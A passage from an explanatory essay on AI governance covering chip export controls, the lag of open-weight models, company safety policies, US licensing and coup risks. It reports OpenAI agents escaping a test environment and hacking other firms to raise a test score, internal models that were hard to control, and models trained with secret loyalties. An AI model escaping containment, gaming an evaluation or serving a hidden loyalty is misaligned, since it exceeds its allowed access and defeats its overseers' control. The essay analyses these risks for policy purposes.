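| Models some months behind | Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta | China, United States |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | United States |
| Memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands |

The table lists 13 companies and five governments. If ten people in each had a real say, 180 people would control the technology, not many more than the 140 or so who met at Asilomar.

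Hardware is a chokepoint for training new models. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Dutch government has never let ASML sell its best chipmaking machines there. But a government can lift its restrictions, or its rival can find another supplier. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a chip one generation behind its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The same month, Reuters reported that engineers in Shenzhen had built a prototype of a machine like ASML's, though it had not yet made a working chip.

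Rivals might also use chips to check on each other. A data centre large enough to train a leading model uses as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite photographs, but the photographs cannot show what its chips are computing. A bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require advanced chips to report their location. A treaty limiting AI would need some check of this kind, because a country could gain a great deal by secretly breaking the treaty.

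### How long does a capability stay with a few?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) how AI can spread and remain concentrated at the same time. As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, training a model to a given standard costs less, so more developers can afford it (the *access effect*). But the richest developers also get better models for their money (the *performance effect*).

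In a simple version of the model, a developer's results depend on its budget multiplied by the efficiency of current methods and chips, which grows by a factor of *g* each year. A developer with only 1/*r* of the leader's budget then reaches the leader's present level after

log *r* / log *g*

years. If the follower has a hundredth of the leader's budget and efficiency quadruples every year, this takes about 3.3 years. By then the leader gets a hundred times as much out of its own budget, so it is still ahead unless extra computing has stopped improving models. The biggest investors therefore tend to reach a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues conclude that these investors have a particular responsibility to test their models and share what they learn, and that governments should prepare for the capability to become common.

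Followers do not have to wait that long if somebody gives them a finished model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

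Most other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* found a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. That suggests the public tests make open-weight models look more capable than they are. All these estimates start from a model's public release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, so a capability may stay with a few people for longer than the published figures suggest.

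Open-weight models can already do some dangerous things. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users. Anyone who can rent the hardware may now have an ability that, a few months earlier, might have been limited to the staff and customers of some closely watched companies.

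A single developer can make the choice to publish a model's weights on everyone's behalf, a clear case of the unilateralist's curse. The developer cannot reverse that choice because, as Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Restricting chips can still make the next model harder to train, but it does much less to limit the use of files that people have already downloaded.

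### Is it better to restrict AI or to prepare for it?

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that governments cannot keep a capability scarce for long without increasingly intrusive controls. She instead proposes preparing defences in the period between a capability's first appearance and its general availability, which she calls an *adaptation buffer*. If a new model could help amateurs make a pathogen, for example, governments could use the time to tighten DNA screening and improve disease surveillance.

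Anthropic's Claude Mythos model suggests roughly how long the buffer is. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos could find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, and at first offered it only to selected organisations. In June it released Fable 5, a version with the same underlying abilities and more safeguards. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall score than Fable 5, became available to download on 4 November. Defenders therefore had about seven months from the first announcement before an open-weight model of similar general ability appeared, although a similar overall score does not guarantee the same skill at hacking.

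Seven months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, but it is a short time to prepare biological defenses. The first COVID-19 vaccine took almost eleven months to gain approval after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. Congress has still not passed a law on DNA screening. Toner's proposal works much better if preparations begin before the dangerous model exists.

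The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that restricting AI to a few trusted companies would be hard to enforce, would concentrate power, and would make society fragile, because safety would depend on those companies never making a serious mistake. They prefer *resilience*, which means strengthening whatever an attacker would target. They point out that a model used to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a salesman or a fraudster, so the better defence is in email systems and browsers. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before attackers do.

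Resilience requires action from far more people than restriction does, but they mostly need to be competent rather than kind. If each of a country's 1,000 water companies has a 99 per cent chance of installing a security update in time, about ten will be exposed. That is bad for their customers but not a catastrophe for the country. A single release of a contagious pathogen, however, can reach everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore convincing for fraud and most hacking, but much less so for weapons that need to succeed only once. They also expect AI to change society over decades, which would leave more time to adapt than the pace of change in 2026 suggests.

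### Have the companies restrained themselves?

Until defences are ready, safety depends largely on the companies with the strongest models. These companies have published rules for when they would hold a model back, and have since loosened some of those rules. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training stronger models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to stop even if other companies did not, reasoning that if one careful company paused, less careful ones would set the pace. Since April 2025, OpenAI's policy has allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

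Such rules make each company's restraint depend on what it expects the others to do, which makes restraint difficult when there are so many companies. In the earlier example of two fearful governments, each held back if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would. A company would have to be about 94 per cent sure of each of seven independent rivals to be two-thirds sure that all of them would hold back. It has little reason to be that confident. Axios reported on a set of safety grades in which DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba failed one category because they had published no safety framework.

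A company that refuses work may also lose it to a competitor. According to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

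AI companies gained a stronger reason to slow down in July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, to get a better score on a security test. Nobody had asked the agents to do this, and OpenAI paused some of its training. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories said that competition prevented any one company from slowing down alone, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma.

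OpenAI then did slow down alone, but only briefly. In August it delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Anthropic said the same week that it did not need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. OpenAI released Astra in early September and, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), initially limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. A company can therefore delay a release alone for some weeks, but nobody has tested whether one could do so for a year.

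Many of the people closest to the technology doubt that this is enough. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some employees think the problem has a technical solution, while others want to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit before safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

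Companies driven by greed would resist a rule that bound everyone, whereas companies that were only afraid of their rivals would welcome it. The evidence about which motive drives them is mixed. Amodei called for binding regulation in June, and OpenAI helped to word the July statement. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to a political fund of over 100 million dollars that campaigns against politicians who favour strict state AI laws. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic said companies keep building both because of commercial pressure and because they fear "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026).

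Fear of China complicates any American slowdown. If American companies stopped for three months and the Chinese developer Moonshot did not, Moonshot might catch up with the best public models. But some of the followers' speed may come from copying the leaders. Amodei has complained of "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. A pause in releases would give such developers less to copy, so they might slow down too, though it is unclear by how much. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, calls for voluntary slowdowns, followed by shared safety standards that auditors or governments enforce. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

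### What did the US government do?

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

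Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it was concerned that hostile users could get around their safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Those barred included some of Anthropic's employees, so the company suspended access for everybody. As Bove describes, the government first let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of June. Anthropic said it would let the authorities test its future leading models before release.

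OpenAI apparently learned the lesson. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, then waited until July for permission to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is voluntary in name only.

A handful of officials had done in a few weeks what years of public campaigning had not. They did not need a new law, a vote or a change in anyone's morals. But the same speed makes the arrangement easy to abuse. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published the scheme, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. He had warned in his earlier article that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold up a company's product while approving its competitor's. Just Security,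 a legal journal, argues that compulsory licensing would need authority from Congress, which the June order did not cite.

Some critics doubted that safety was the motive. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one suspects the administration of using the law to punish Anthropic after their dispute over military uses. That is hard to prove, since officials also gave a plausible security reason and lifted the controls fairly quickly. Published criteria and a right of appeal would make it easier to tell whether safety was the motive. They need not slow officials down much, because a court could review an emergency order after it took effect.

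The controls also cover only part of the problem. The American government can stop Anthropic from offering a model, but it can't stop Moonshot. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the government considered banning open-weight models and decided against it. A ban would have kept some models off American websites without stopping people elsewhere from downloading them.

### What does the public add?

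Americans are more worried about AI than their government's usual policy suggests. In an NBC News poll of March 2026, 57 per cent of registered voters said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34 per cent said the opposite. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In that survey, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it, while 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in such results, but a modest bias in the questions would hardly explain a gap that large.

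In October 2025 the same institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers could build superintelligence safely. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the nationalist broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama.

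People as different as Bannon and Rice could sign the same statement without sharing a morality. They only had to agree that superintelligence might be bad for them and for people they care about. Much of the public's concern looks like self-protection too. People worry about their jobs and their children, and the Center for American Progress describes distrust of AI turning into anger at data centres, which residents often blame for higher electricity bills. As with an engineered pandemic, voters who fear for their own lives don't have to care about strangers to want the government to act.

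The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" are harder to classify. Many own shares in their companies, so a slowdown could cost them a lot of money. Their willingness to sign anyway suggests some conscience, but they may also be frightened for themselves, and signing a statement that asks the government to restrain all companies at once requires fairly little sacrifice. Resigning, as the Anthropic researcher did, is better evidence of a moral motive.

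Self-interest could also turn voters against a slowdown. About 40 per cent of the value of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, according to Axios. If a pause halved that part of the market's value, a pension fund that held the whole market would lose a fifth of its money. Pollsters rarely ask people whether they would accept such a loss. The public might well support a pause in principle and then blame the politicians who introduced it for the losses.

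Public concern has so far produced more proposals than laws in Congress. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning signs, and would pause advanced AI development. The bill has not passed, which is not very surprising, since majority opinion by itself seems to affect American policy only weakly.

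States have done more. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and protect employees who warn of danger. New York passed a similar law. Because the leading American developers are based in California, its legislature can regulate all of them without persuading the rest of the country. Neither law needed a mass movement, although legislators presumably knew that few voters would object. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against an earlier proposal to block such laws.

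Voters have therefore contributed mainly by making it safe for politicians to support these rules, though they have not designed any of them. Public support could matter a great deal if the American and Chinese governments ever negotiated a slowdown, since the US Senate would probably have to approve a treaty.

### Could a small group seize power without helpers?

Reserving the strongest models for a few companies would mean fewer people could misuse them, but it would give those companies an enormous advantage. Mills reports that employees are debating this tradeoff. Anthropic was already using a model it called Model 2 heavily for its own work and had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

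*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the danger that AI could help someone seize power illegally. Anyone attempting this has always needed helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and helpers can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet officials who had detained Gorbachev planned an assault on the Russian parliament. Commanders of the elite units refused to carry it out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

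Suppose a coup needs 100 people, each with a 95 per cent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the coup needs only five people, the chance is about 77 per cent. Real soldiers watch what others do, so they are more likely to obey or refuse together than if they decided independently. But a plot that needs fewer people still gives fewer people a chance to stop it.

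Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways AI could make this possible. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could train a *secret loyalty* into a model, which would then serve the developer's aims after governments and armies had adopted it. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's, and use it to plan, persuade and hack. Pachocki has a related worry, because he expects "a few people operating a large computer" to be able to do work that now takes thousands of experts.

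The danger of a coup reverses part of the earlier argument about numbers. Each additional person who can make a dangerous pathogen adds to the risk, but a coup becomes less likely the more people it needs, provided some of them have a conscience. The morals of ordinary soldiers and officials are therefore a safeguard, which AI could remove by making their cooperation unnecessary, even if nobody's morals got worse.

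One remedy is to give AI systems something like the conscience of the soldiers they replace, by training them to refuse illegal orders whoever gives them. In some ways this is easier than moral bioenhancement. A company can retrain a model without its consent, and every copy changes at once, whereas Persson and Savulescu would have needed to treat hundreds of millions of people. But the training methods are unreliable. Pachocki wants AI to act with honesty, integrity and love for humanity, and admits that current training may fail in new situations. Identical copies would also tend to fail together, because they would all share any secret loyalty the model had. In an army where one soldier in twenty is corrupt, the other nineteen may still resist.

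Davidson and his colleagues therefore want outsiders to check models for secret loyalties, several independent groups to have access to the most capable systems, and developers to limit what their own executives can use AI for. These rules would have to bind perhaps a few dozen people, who would be restricting themselves. The July statement makes such self-restriction slightly more plausible, because some of these people have already asked for outside limits, though on the speed of development rather than on their own power.

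Sceptics can reply that AI cannot yet patrol a street or guard a prisoner, so anyone planning a coup still needs people with guns. Competition also protects against coups. If the best open-weight model is only three months behind the leading model, a group that tried to seize power would face opponents whose AI is almost as good as its own. This is probably the best argument for letting capabilities spread, but it conflicts with the case for restricting them to prevent terrorism.

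The protection might not last. If AI made AI research ten times faster, a 93-day lead would contain as much progress as two and a half years does now. A leader that kept its new models private could then get far ahead before its competitors found out.

### What if nobody needs the public?

People might lose their influence without any coup. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI could do all this work more cheaply, each company and government would have a reason to replace people with it, and would then depend on them less. None of these decisions would have to be malicious. A government that kept its human officials out of principle might fall behind one that replaced them.

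The argument resembles the theory that leaders serve whoever keeps them in office. In the United States, most federal revenue comes from taxes on individuals' incomes and wages, so a government that let its people become too sick or too poor to work would soon run out of money. If most revenue came instead from a few AI companies, the government would lose much less money by neglecting the public. Some states that depend on oil revenue are a partial precedent because their rulers need few workers and can often ignore the rest of the population.

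Kulveit and his colleagues add that the losses could reinforce each other. People who had lost economic power would find it harder to influence the state, and AI companies could use the power they had gained to lobby for rules that helped AI replace more workers. Retraining people or sharing the profits might slow this, but someone would have to keep making the state do it.

There are good reasons to doubt that people would lose political influence if AI did their work. People can vote whether or not they work, and retired people, who produce little, are among the most influential voters in most democracies. Norway has been rich in oil for half a century and is still one of the most democratic countries in the world. AI could also increase citizens' influence by helping them understand legislation, organise, and check on officials.

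These examples are less reassuring than they seem. Retired people have the sympathy of workers who expect to retire themselves. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, while many countries that found it under weak governments are still autocracies. If AI wealth has the same effect, countries with good institutions may keep them, which is some reason for optimism about Norway but much less about China. It is also a reason to strengthen institutions before that wealth arrives.

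Employees can have a lot of influence over AI companies. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Whether that made the world safer is debatable, but the threat worked because the company could not operate without them. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic added to its own systems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. Employees who want a say in what these companies build can demand it more effectively now than once the companies can manage without them.
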